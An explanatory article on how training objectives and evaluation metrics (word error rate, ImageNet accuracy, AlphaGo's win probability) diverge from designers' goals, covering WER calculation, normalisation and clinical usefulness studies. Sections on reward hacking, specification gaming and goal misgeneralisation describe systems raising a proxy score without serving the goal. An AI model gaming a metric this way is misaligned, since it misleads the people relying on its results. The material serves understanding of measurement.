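# Word error rate, classification accuracy and win probability as objectives, and how they diverge from what designers want

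## Goals, metrics and training objectives

Researchers and companies use word error rate, classification accuracy and win probability to build and compare machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples or practice instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training such a system requires a number to improve, and its developers need a number to measure whether it has improved. Both numbers stand in for something that people want but can rarely describe in full, such as a usable transcript, a correctly named picture or a good game of Go. They work well much of the time, but they also fail in ways that people who choose metrics, or buy systems based on them, can learn to expect.

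Speech recognisers are usually judged by counting the words they get wrong against a human transcript. Researchers have long compared them on shared recordings, and in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) count one such collection, TIMIT, among the oldest benchmark datasets. In the *Introduction* to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, a driver asks a phone for "directions to Blue Bottle coffee shop" and the phone opens a map. Dropping "to" and writing "Blue Bonnet" would each count as one error, but only the second would send the driver to the wrong place.

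An image classifier picks a name for a photograph from a fixed list. Its builders compare that name with a label people attached to the picture beforehand and report how often the two agree. The best-known test of this kind is the ImageNet Challenge, which has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount how researchers reduced the reported error rate from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and how the field came to treat the challenge as a measure of progress in computer vision. Few people who need a classifier need it to tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer, but doing so became a matter of serious rivalry between companies, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

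In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory, and the player with more points at the end wins, whatever the margin. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, reports that DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March of that year. AlphaGo picks moves that raise its estimated chance of winning. Programs of this type do so "without any knowledge of the game score difference", according to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018). In May 2017, AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by half a point, according to Google's press notice *Day 1* (2017). In a match, a half-point win counts the same as any other win, but people who study a program's games or play it with a handicap may want something else from it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that a later program,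 KataGo, was designed to give the score some weight for those two uses.

### Models, training data and test sets

A phone's microphone delivers roughly 44,000 readings a second, and nobody knows how to write rules for recognising the word "Alexa" from them. Dive into Deep Learning describes how programmers instead write a flexible program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They collect examples, called training data, such as sound clips labelled by whether they contain the word. A second program then adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the first program's answers on those examples. The first program, with its parameters fixed, is called the model.

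A model can do well on its training data by memorising it, so builders judge it on a test set, examples that play no part in training. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's researchers ran into this problem. They wanted a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, to predict the winner from a Go position. They first trained it on complete games from an online Go server. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, and the network memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions. The researchers then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program played against itself. With this data, the training and test errors were 0.226 and 0.234, so close that the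 network can have memorised little.

A benchmark combines a task, a test set, a metric and a public ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded ambitious early work on vision and translation but struggled to tell whether any of it had made progress. In the late 1980s, the agency turned to narrow tasks with public training data and unseen test data, so that progress could be measured with a score.

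### Goal, metric and training objective

The goal is what the designers or users want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. A metric is a number computed from the system's outputs to judge it or compare it with other systems. A training objective is the function that training raises or lowers, called a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better.

The word "accuracy" can blur the difference between a goal, a metric and a training objective. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the metric need not be the function the model was trained on, and for classifiers it usually isn't. A small change to one parameter usually leaves every answer, and therefore the error rate, unchanged, so the error rate doesn't show the training program which way to adjust the parameter. Builders therefore train on a smoother substitute. Russell (2022) argues in *If We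 Succeed* that success lies in "the real-world consequences of deploying the system" and that accuracy cannot measure it. For example, a speech recogniser in a hospital succeeds if its notes are safe to act on, which no test set records.

AlphaGo's training shows the difference between two objectives clearly, because the researchers changed the objective but kept the network's design. Silver and colleagues first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online server to give a high probability to the move the human player had chosen. The metric for this objective was the share of expert moves predicted correctly, and the network reached 57.0%, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. They then continued training the same network from the same parameters, with a new reward of +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it. They describe this as a move towards "the correct goal of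 winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". The retrained network beat the move predictor in more than 80% of their games.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, distinguishes three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of the objective that matches the designer's wishes completely. The design specification is the stand-in that the designer actually builds into the system. The revealed specification is what the system does in use. The distinction appeared earlier in a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind, which *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced. According to Analytics India Magazine, that post's shorthand for the three levels is "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour".

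For image classification, the ideal specification is a model that classifies any image correctly. The design specification, as Rudner and Toner describe it, is a model that makes as few mistakes as possible on a fixed set of labelled training images. They note that this is a simplification, since most methods minimise a related measure called cross-entropy. The revealed specification is how the finished classifier behaves on the images it receives.

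Designers ideally want a classifier that labels any image correctly, but the objective they use measures agreement with stored labels on a particular collection of images. Both changes are reasonable, but both can cause problems. Rudner and Toner count image classification among the tasks for which a good-enough substitute objective was relatively easy to find. Russell thinks a fixed objective may also be appropriate for games and puzzles. He contrasts these with recommending medical treatments, where the wishes of patients, families, doctors and insurers differ from case to case and aren't known at the start.

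A different gap lies between the design and the behaviour. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that small corruptions of a picture sharply reduce the performance of models that do well on ImageNet, although the objective has not changed. DeepMind (2022) describes a harder case, which a better training objective would not have prevented. In goal misgeneralisation, a system trained on a correct specification stays competent in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal.

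The metric measures the revealed specification on a sample of inputs and is not a separate level in this scheme. It can be wrong even when the behaviour is fine. For example, a classifier may classify an image exactly as its owner wants and still be marked wrong because the reference label is mistaken.

### When a metric diverges from a goal

A metric diverges from a goal, or misrepresents it, when it ranks system A above system B although B serves the goal better. The definition concerns order only. A classifier that scores 90% in testing and 78% in use has a misleading score, but if its rivals lose about as much, a buyer who goes by the score still buys the best one. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, a paper from June 2026 on comparing systems, likewise requires of a valid measure that it (*Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, 2026)

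 agree with the true order of the systems.

In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set following the original procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their ranking. A buyer can use a stable ranking to judge which classifier will agree with more labels on other pictures, but it doesn't show whether agreement with labels is what the buyer needs. For that, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask that the metric reflect the practical and ethical consequences of right and wrong predictions in the application.

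AlphaGo's developers trained one network to predict human moves, then another to win games. The second was much stronger when the two played each other, but the first worked better in the full program, which looks ahead through possible continuations and uses a network to suggest which moves to consider. Choosing this component by its head-to-head win rate would therefore have produced a weaker AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues presume that the move predictor worked better because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins concentrates on the single best one.

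Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the idea of a reversal into mathematics. A policy, π, is the rule by which a program chooses its actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect to collect. Let J₁ be the stand-in reward and J₂ the true one. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

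Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each room at one point and the stand-in reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic then earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, though the owner values these plans at 1 and 2, so the reward reverses the owner's ranking. If the reward omits only the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's ranking of two plans. Equal weights can also cause a reversal. If the reward gives one point per room but the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3, the reward ranks attic plus bedroom above the kitchen alone, by 2 to 1, while the owner prefers the kitchen, by 3 to 2.5. If the kitchen is worth only 2, the reversal disappears. A crude metric can therefore be safe, depending on how much the things it treats as equal differ in value.

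Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy counts as a candidate, including those that act partly at random, two rewards will always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard of no reversals "clearly too restrictive" and proposes that reward hacking has occurred when the true reward falls below a threshold. That definition suits someone who is training one system and wants to know whether the result is acceptable. Someone choosing from a shortlist of five recognisers only needs to know whether the metric reverses any pair on the list, which they can test.

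### Choosing by a metric is also optimisation

Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" for any search that tends to move towards higher scores on a stand-in metric. This includes choosing between finished products as well as training. A hospital that tries twenty speech recognisers and buys the one with the lowest word error rate has optimised word error rate, even if no supplier trained a recogniser to minimise it.

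When several systems take the same test, chance inflates the best score. Suppose twenty classifiers each have a long-run accuracy of 80%, and a buyer tests them on 1,000 pictures. Their scores will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the classifiers err independently, the best score will average about 82.4%, even though the classifier that earned it is no better than the others. A larger test set shrinks this effect but doesn't help with faults that the metric doesn't measure. The speech recogniser with the lowest word error rate may be the best at "the" and "to" and the worst at drug names, and testing on more recordings of the same kind will only make its lead more certain.

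ImageNet's test set held up better under years of competition than Goodhart's law suggests. Researchers kept reusing the same test pictures and copying whatever had scored well, so statisticians had reason to expect that models would become fitted to those particular pictures. When Recht and colleagues tested models on new pictures, accuracy dropped, but it dropped less for the more recent and more accurate models. Fitting to the original pictures should not have produced that pattern, so they attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the new ones.

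Four sources of divergence recur in speech recognition, image classification and Go:

- The metric counts unequal mistakes equally, as when a missing "to" and a wrong shop name each cost one word.
- The stored right answer is wrong or incomplete: by an estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, about 20% of ImageNet pictures have several plausible labels, and the dataset keeps one.
- An average hides particular cases, so that a skin cancer classifier can score well overall and still fail on black skin, which Dive into Deep Learning imagines missing from its training data.
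- Optimisation finds ways to raise the number alone, much like the student in Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) who copies a classmate's homework and gets the right answers without learning the material.

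## Computing word error rate

Word error rate (WER) measures how much a recogniser's output differs from a reference transcript, a text of the same recording that a person has written or checked. An evaluator obtains the reference, applies the same clean-up rules to both texts (normalisation), aligns them word by word, counts the differences and divides by the number of words in the reference. A program handles everything after the first step, but the evaluator decides what the reference should contain and which differences to ignore. Those decisions can change the WER by more than the difference between two competing products.

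Suppose someone dictates "Call me at noon." and the recogniser returns "call at new moon". After both texts are put in lower case and the full stop is removed, each has four words.

### Aligning, counting and dividing

The texts can differ in three ways. A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a reference word missing from the output, and an insertion is an extra word in the output. If S, D and I are the numbers of each and N is the number of words in the reference, then

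WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Two texts can usually line up in many ways, and the standard calculation takes the fewest errors that any alignment allows. This minimum is the Levenshtein distance, which the mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. Trying every alignment would take far too long for a real transcript, so programs build the answer up from shorter stretches of text. Let d(i, j) be the fewest edits that turn the first i words of the reference into the first j words of the output. Turning i words into nothing takes i deletions, so d(i, 0) = i. Turning nothing into j words takes j insertions, so d(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of these three:

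- d(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes reference word i;
- d(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts output word j;
- d(i − 1, j − 1) + c, which pairs the two words, with c = 0 if they are the same and c = 1 if they differ.

For the dictated message, with the reference down the side and the output along the top, the full table is:

| | (start) | call | at | new | moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
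| call | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| me | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| at | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| noon | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom right cell holds the answer, 3 edits. Divided by 4 reference words, that makes a WER of 75%.

Tracing back through the table shows which edits produced the 3, and here more than one alignment is possible. One pairs the words in order, replacing "me" with "at", "at" with "new" and "noon" with "moon", which makes three substitutions. Another deletes "me", matches "at", inserts "new" and replaces "noon" with "moon", which makes one deletion, one insertion and one substitution. Both give the same WER, but only the second counts "at" as correctly recognised.

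Some scoring tools break such ties with unequal weights. In *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, a survey of the metric's versions, von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) mention a setting that gives each insertion or deletion a weight of 4 and each substitution a weight of 3. The three substitutions then total 9 and the mixed alignment 11, so the tool reports three substitutions. These weights can also change the WER. If the reference is "please call me at noon" and the output is "me at noon on Monday", the minimum is four errors, two deletions and two insertions, which gives a WER of 80%. But those four errors have a total weight of 16, while five substitutions total 15, so a tool that counts errors along the alignment with the lowest total weight reports 100%.

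### Rates above 100% and averages

WER can exceed 100% because N stays fixed however many words the recogniser adds. If the reference is "yes" and the output is "yes I am sure", three insertions divided by one reference word give a WER of 300%. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026) identifies looping, where a recogniser gets stuck and keeps producing words, as one cause of very high rates. The *Open Danish ASR Leaderboard* lists two small versions of Whisper, OpenAI's openly released recogniser, with average rates above 100%. A WER of 20% doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of the words are right, because some of the errors may be extra words.

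There are two common ways to compute a single WER for a test set of many recordings. Suppose one recording has 1 error in 2 words and another has 2 errors in 98 words. Pooling divides the total errors by the total words, which gives 3 in 100, or 3%. Averaging the two rates, 50% and about 2%, gives about 26%, because the two-word recording counts as much as the long one. Von Neumann and colleagues define WER for a dataset as the pooled figure. Pooling can also include silent recordings, which have no error rate of their own because they have no reference words. Any words the recogniser outputs for them can still be added to the total errors.

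Public rankings often average WERs across datasets. The Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, compared 86 systems by March 2026. It sorts them by their average WER on several datasets, as Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open ASR Leaderboard*. Three hours of TED talks therefore count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings. This keeps the largest dataset from deciding the ranking, but it also lets a developer climb by improving on one small dataset. In *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), Hugging Face gives that risk as a reason for adding private test recordings, for which it publishes only combined scores. Users can choose which datasets to include in the average and see how the ranking changes.

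### Normalisation rules

Many evaluators take their clean-up rules from Whisper's published code. Whisper's English normaliser converts text to lowercase, removes punctuation, bracketed text and fillers such as "um", expands contractions, changes British spellings to American ones and writes numbers as digits. The Open ASR Leaderboard follows it closely.

*Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal D K, James and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much text normalization rules can change WER. The reference is "The colour drained from his face; he immediately apologised." and the output is "The color drained from his face. He immediately apologized." Without normalization, four of the nine words differ, so the WER is 44%. Ignoring capitals and punctuation leaves only the two spelling differences, which lowers the WER to 22%. Also mapping both texts to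 American spelling lowers it to zero.

On real output the effect is smaller but still considerable. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven live dictation systems in October and November 2026, two of them also in a clean-up mode. On speech from a quiet room, applying the Whisper normaliser lowered every score by between 1.0 and 3.8 percentage points. The order of the systems hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean no change). *OpenWER* (Kuhn and Zimmermann, 2026) scored nearly 700,000 machine transcripts in 52 languages with three tools. The average word error rate was 43.4% with the rules of JiWER, a popular scoring library, 39.6% with Whisper's and 35.7% with OpenWER's own, which also ignore differences in how compound words are split.

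A buyer who compares scores from two companies' websites may therefore be comparing two normalisers. A single ranking applies the same rules to every system, but a rule may still help one system more than another. Numbers are the clearest case, since some recognisers write "25" and others "twenty-five". In *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) ran Whisper on English speeches from the European Parliament, first in its usual form, which mostly writes digits, and then with a prompt that made it spell numbers out. Against a reference with spelled-out numbers, the prompted version had a slightly lower error rate, 8.38% against 8.46%. After they converted the numbers in both texts to digits, the prompted version had the higher error rate, 8.36% against 7.87%, which showed that the spelling of numbers had hidden a real loss of accuracy.

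That difference of 0.08 points is larger than the gaps between neighbouring systems at the top of the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026, where the first three stood at 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%. The leaderboard converts English numbers, which removes most of this problem. Whisper's rules for other languages leave numbers unchanged, and Kacprzak and Fraś found distortions of up to about 2 points on Polish parliamentary recordings.

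Converting numbers to digits also changes N. Written out, the year 1984 takes one word in German, three in English and six in French. If a ten-word French sentence contains the year and the recogniser makes one error elsewhere, the WER is 10%. Writing the year as digits shortens the reference to five words and raises the WER to 20% for the same error.

Normalising the text before scoring can itself add errors. Kacprzak and Fraś give the reference "It's twelve twenty-five" and the correct output "It's 12:25". Whisper's normaliser turns them into "it is 1225" and "it is 12 25", which counts as two errors against a three-word reference. In their most extreme example, the normaliser merges a spoken list of five numbers into the number 3002, and a correct output gets a word error rate of 500%.

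Normalisation can also make a recogniser look better than it is. Outside English, the Whisper rules replace Unicode marks with spaces. These marks include vowel signs in Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam, so the replacement splits words into separate consonants. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, measured the effect with a small Whisper model. Normalisation lowered its WER by 5.1 points in English and by 152.2 points in Malayalam, where it had been 287.4%. They attribute the fall in the Indian languages to the extra "words" that the splitting adds to the reference, which raise N. Meta and AssemblyAI had adopted the same routine for their evaluations.

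### What the reference should contain

People repeat and correct themselves as they talk, and a reference transcript can either keep those words or leave them out. Removing "um" from the reference and the system's output still leaves repeated and restarted phrases. In the Open ASR Leaderboard's test sets, the transcripts of business meetings keep such words, while those of audiobooks don't.

Mansoor and colleagues measured what the choice is worth. One of them read out 106 written messages and departed from the script in 85. The team then scored every system twice, against the script (what the speaker meant to send) and against a record of the words actually spoken. Two of the products, Google's Gemini and ElevenLabs, offer a setting that removes repeats and self-corrections. Their WERs on the messages read in a quiet room were:

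| System and setting | Against the script | Against the spoken words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini, clean-up on | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| ElevenLabs, default | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| ElevenLabs, clean-up on | 5.1% | 4.5% |

Gemini scores better with clean-up when the reference is the script, but better with the default setting when the reference is the spoken words. The default setting's lead could be due to chance, and it disappears under stricter rules for building the spoken reference, so only the advantage of clean-up against the script is clear. ElevenLabs scores better with clean-up against both references, because most of the extra words in its default output were never spoken. The right reference depends on the user, since someone dictating emails wants the script but a court reporter needs the spoken words.

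Spelling causes larger differences in languages without a settled standard. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) asked experienced transcribers to correct a recogniser's output in 22 languages, then compared the corrected texts with the original human transcripts. The two versions differed by an average WER of 20.4%, so a recogniser that reproduced one perfectly would score about 20% against the other. Some of the difference came from unclear audio and mistakes by the original transcribers, but much of it was due to legitimate alternatives, such as different spellings of English loanwords.

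They let the reference hold several answers. A language model proposed variants for each word in context, 61 native speakers corrected the lists, and the scoring program accepted any listed variant. Checking the lists took 1.2 minutes per recording, half the time of a fresh transcription. The WER of one leading model, Canary, fell by 6.3 points on average. That fall alone is weak evidence, because accepting more answers can only lower a score. The change in the gap between Canary and Gemini is stronger evidence. It shrank from 18.1 points to 11.5, and in Tamil from 17.4 to 4.3. Much of Gemini's apparent weakness in Tamil came from spelling words differently from the original reference. Josh Talks (2026) now uses this scoring for Voice of India, a public benchmark of 15 languages.

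Errors and inconsistencies in the reference transcripts limit how low the word error rate can go. Kacprzak and Fraś checked 130 Polish recordings and had to discard two whose transcripts belonged to different audio. In *Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark*, Peckham, Ong and colleagues (2025) warn of an "irreducible error rate" on a benchmark for Faetar, a language with little recorded speech, because no recogniser can predict an inconsistent transcriber's choices from the sound.

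### Counting characters instead of words

The formula assumes that everyone agrees where words begin and end, which isn't always true even in English. Ouzerrout (2024), in *Universal-WER*, points out that writing "key board" for "keyboard" counts as two errors, a substitution and an insertion, for one misplaced space. Kuhn and Zimmermann's tool avoids this by checking whether neighbouring words match the other text when joined. This lowered the average WER from 27.7% to 25.3%, though the effect was tiny in some languages and large in others. The drawback is that the tool also treats "set up" and "setup" as the same word.

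Chinese and Thai put no spaces between words, so an evaluator would first have to divide the text into words, and two reasonable people might divide it differently. The usual solution is to apply the same calculation to characters. The character error rate (CER) is the fewest character edits that turn the reference into the output, divided by the number of characters in the reference. "Call me at noon" has 15 characters with its spaces, and 6 edits turn it into "call at new moon", so the CER is 40%, compared with a WER of 75%. Most of the difference comes from near misses such as "moon" for "noon", which count as a whole wrong word in WER but only one wrong letter in CER.

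Differences in spacing also affect CER less than WER. Thennal D K and colleagues give the example of a Sanskrit expression that can be written as one word or two, where the difference produces a WER of 200% but a CER of 7.7%. They recommend CER for multilingual comparisons, partly because it agreed better with people's ratings in the three languages they tried. CER still depends on the writing system, and the same Mandarin sentence written in traditional and simplified characters differs by a CER of 37.5%.

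Readers of published results may need to check which unit was used, because it isn't always clear from the label. Mansoor and colleagues count each Chinese character as one unit but call the result WER. Whisper's normaliser has the same effect because it inserts spaces between Chinese characters.

### Several speakers in a long recording

The standard calculation compares two sequences of words. A meeting has several speakers, and a system that transcribes it may return a separate text for each voice it detects, under generic labels such as "speaker 1". Evaluators must decide which reference text to compare with which output before they can count errors. Von Neumann and colleagues describe several ways to do this and conclude that none suits every purpose.

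Suppose Ana says "shall we start", Ben answers "not yet" and Ana replies "fine". The system gets all six words right but places "fine" under Ben's label. The most widely used version of WER for multi-speaker transcripts, cpWER (concatenated minimum-permutation WER), joins each speaker's words into one text and does the same for each label. It then tries every pairing of speakers with labels and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Here "fine" counts as a deletion from Ana's text and an insertion in Ben's, so the cpWER is two errors in six words, or 33%.

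Some systems separate overlapping voices without trying to identify the speakers, so it would be unfair to count missing or wrong speaker labels as errors. For these systems, ORC-WER (optimal reference combination WER) assigns each utterance in the reference to whichever output text gives the fewest errors overall. It groups "Fine" with Ben's words, so the score is 0%. MIMO-WER (multiple input multiple output WER) also allows the system to change the order of utterances by different people, as long as each person's own utterances stay in order.

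The search can require a lot of computation, since two output texts and 20 utterances already give more than a million possible assignments for ORC-WER. Von Neumann and colleagues offer a faster approximate method, which came within 0.1% of the exact answer in their experiments. To measure how much of a cpWER comes from speaker confusion, they propose recomputing it with the speaker labels corrected to give the fewest errors, then subtracting the result from the original. In the example, the corrected score is 0%, so speaker confusion accounts for all 33 points.

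Ordinary alignment ignores time, which can hide errors in long recordings. Suppose a participant says only "yes", in minute 2. The system misses it but mistakes a noise in minute 40 for the same person saying "yes". The two words match, so the word error rate is 0%. Time-constrained versions don't match words that are further apart than a fixed tolerance, called the collar, so they count this case as a deletion and an insertion. Evaluators have to use the same collar for every system they compare.

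They also need a time for each word. Many systems don't supply one, so scoring programs estimate it by dividing up the time span of a longer segment. Von Neumann and colleagues advise using only the midpoint of each word's estimated time span in the system's output. Otherwise a developer could split single words off from a segment and stretch their time spans to gain extra matches without improving the transcription.

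## Checking whether a lower word error rate gives a more useful transcript

Suppose a doctor dictates "the patient has no history of asthma" and two recognisers transcribe it. One drops "no", which reverses the meaning but is only one error in seven words, giving a WER of 14%. The other writes "a patient has no histories of asthma", which has two errors and a WER of 29% but keeps the meaning. The character error rate is also lower for the transcript that reverses the meaning, at 8% against 17%.

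This example shows that WER can misrank two transcripts, but not how often that happens over hours of speech, where a recogniser that makes fewer errors overall may well make fewer serious ones too. To find out, researchers have measured how well people or programs perform a task using the transcripts, and have asked readers which of two transcripts they prefer.

### Spoken commands

*Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (Wang, Acero and Chelba, 2003) tested whether a program can more easily work out what a user wants when the speech recogniser gets fewer words wrong, as most speech researchers then assumed. The test used 469 spoken requests for travel information. For each one, a program had to identify the type of request, such as a flight search, and fill in slots, such as the departure city.

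A recogniser's language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is, which helps the recogniser choose between phrases that sound alike. The researchers compared two of these models. One was a standard model of which words tend to follow which. The other was the understanding program's own grammar, which they had trained to find request types and slots. They ran the comparison with a fast commercial recogniser, then with a slower one trained on recordings of travel requests.

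| Recogniser and language model | WER | Wrong request type | Slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, standard model | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial, understanding grammar | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Travel-trained, standard model | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Travel-trained, understanding grammar | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |

With the commercial recogniser, the grammar made more word errors than the standard model but caused fewer misunderstandings, because its errors tended to fall on words that didn't matter. For example, it turned "a flight that flies from Memphis" into "a flight the flights from Memphis", and the program still found the city. The standard model turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", which lost the airline's name.

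With the travel-trained recogniser, the grammar's advantage on slots almost vanished. Wang and colleagues suggest that slot errors follow WER more closely when WER is low. With both recognisers, a cruder version of the grammar had a higher WER and more misunderstandings than the finished version. WER therefore ranked the two grammars correctly, but it failed to rank models correctly when one had been built for understanding and the other for predicting words.

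WER was also a fairly good guide to how well whole conversations went. Sanders and Le (2004), in *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*, analysed just over 1,200 usable calls that about 290 people made in 2001 to eight experimental systems for booking travel by phone. As WER rose, the share of calls that achieved their purpose fell roughly in a straight line. Callers' willingness to use a system regularly hardly changed until WER passed 35% to 40%. WER had mattered more for task completion in calls made the year before, and Sanders and Le believe that the developers had since got better at completing bookings despite misheard words.

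These systems are obsolete, but the link between WER and understanding persists in current models. *PARSA-Bench* (2026) compares how well models transcribe Persian speech with how well they do other tasks on it. Models with lower WERs were better at translation, reading comprehension, detecting what a speaker wants and finding names. Because a stronger model might simply be better at everything, the paper also compares results on individual recordings. On tasks that depend on the words, a model's answers got steadily worse as its transcription did. The link was much weaker for tasks that depend on tone of voice or cultural knowledge.

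### Translation and search

*Why Word Error Rate Is Not a Good Metric* (He, Deng and Acero, 2011) reports a larger reversal in translation. A program translated the transcript of a 31-minute English lecture into Chinese, and BLEU scored the translation by counting the short word sequences it shared with human translations.

A recogniser of that period scored a sentence on both how well it matched the sound and how likely it was as English. The researchers gradually increased the weight on likely English. WER was lowest, at 19.6%, with a weight of 12. Raising the weight to 18 increased WER to 24.5% but also raised the BLEU score from 33.8 to 35.0.

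The translator had learned mostly from formal text, so it worked better on formal English. When the lecturer said "wanna", the setting with the lower WER transcribed the word correctly, but the translator got it wrong. The other setting produced "want to", which counts as two errors, but the translator got it right.

Neural models have since replaced translators of this kind, and many recognisers now have much lower WERs on clear speech, so the particular weights and scores are of little use today. The mismatch between the two steps persists, though. *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) compared several candidate transcripts of each recording, and the candidate that led to the best translation also had the lowest WER only 45% of the time. That is still much better than chance, since a random pick from even five candidates would match 20% of the time.

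Search accuracy tracks WER more closely. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) reports that the chance of finding the right passage for a spoken question falls as WER rises. Even in American English, where WER was about 5%, the best models did worse with an automatic transcript than with the correct text.

Tasks vary widely in how much error they can tolerate. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) notes that programs can identify a recording's topic even from a very poor transcript. For summaries and question answering, some models get worse even at very low WERs, while others maintain their performance up to 20% or 30%. A single threshold for a "good enough" WER would therefore be wrong for many uses.

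### Finding decisions in meetings

Favre, Cheung and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Human Utility Evaluation of ASR Systems*, tested people instead of programs. They asked 98 students and office workers to play a new manager at a company that makes remote controls. The participants had 25 minutes to find the decisions in a recorded meeting of 32 to 48 minutes. They could watch the video and jump around in it by clicking on a summary made of transcript excerpts, which came either from a human transcript or from one of four recognisers with average WERs between 26.8% and 49.2%.

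Participants earned two points for each decision they found, one for each decision they partly found, and one for each argument for or against a decision. They lost two points for each decision they reported that the meeting hadn't made. These scores had almost no correlation with WER (0.017).

This result is weaker evidence against WER than it seems. Participants didn't always score higher with the human transcript than with an automatic one, and if a perfect transcript doesn't reliably help, no measure of transcript quality can predict the scores well. People could watch the video when an excerpt made no sense, and some were better at the task than others. When Favre and colleagues trained a program to predict which decisions each person would find, the most useful information was about the person, the meeting and the decision. Still, the experiment suggests that cutting WER from 49% to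 27% may be of little help to someone who only uses a transcript to find their place in a recording.

### Clinical conversations

Errors like the missing "no" are most worrying in medicine. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) collected 298 wrongly transcribed patient utterances, some from phone calls after cataract surgery and others from mock GP consultations. Two clinicians compared each transcript with the correct text and judged whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. They chose between no change, a change with minimal clinical impact and a change with significant impact. They agreed on 79% of the utterances before settling their differences.

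The researchers then compared the scores of harmless and seriously misleading transcripts. For most metrics, including WER, the average difference was small. Metrics that compare meanings did somewhat better, but none was reliable.

The researchers left out perfect transcripts and deliberately added some with many errors, so the average WER was 51%. Their result therefore shows only that WER is a poor guide to which faulty utterances are dangerous. They didn't test whether a recogniser with a lower WER produces fewer dangerous utterances, because they used only one recogniser for each set of conversations.

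In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied medical notes that a language model wrote from transcripts. They added noise to 272 mock consultations, transcribed them with Whisper and kept the note-writing model the same. Another language model compared the notes with a list of facts that doctors had checked, and counted a note as unsafe if it had at least one major error that could plausibly increase the risk to the patient.

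Steady background noise raised WER only from 16.54% to 17.25%, but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes, which had been 13.6%. In one recording, Whisper dropped "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash". In another, it changed "flights of stairs" to "steps", so a patient who could climb three or four flights seemed to be breathless after three or four steps.

Anyone using WER to choose between the quiet and noisy recordings here would have chosen correctly. But the difference in WER was so small that a hospital comparing two recognisers 0.71 points apart would probably treat them as equally safe.

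One remedy is to count errors only on important words. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) calculates WER on a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. A fixed list gives the same result each time, whereas results might change if a model decides which words are medical and is later updated. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses the entity error rate, the share of names and specialist terms in the reference that the recogniser doesn't get completely right. Both measures would catch a wrong drug name, but neither would catch the missing "no" in the asthma example, because "asthma" is correct.

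### What readers prefer

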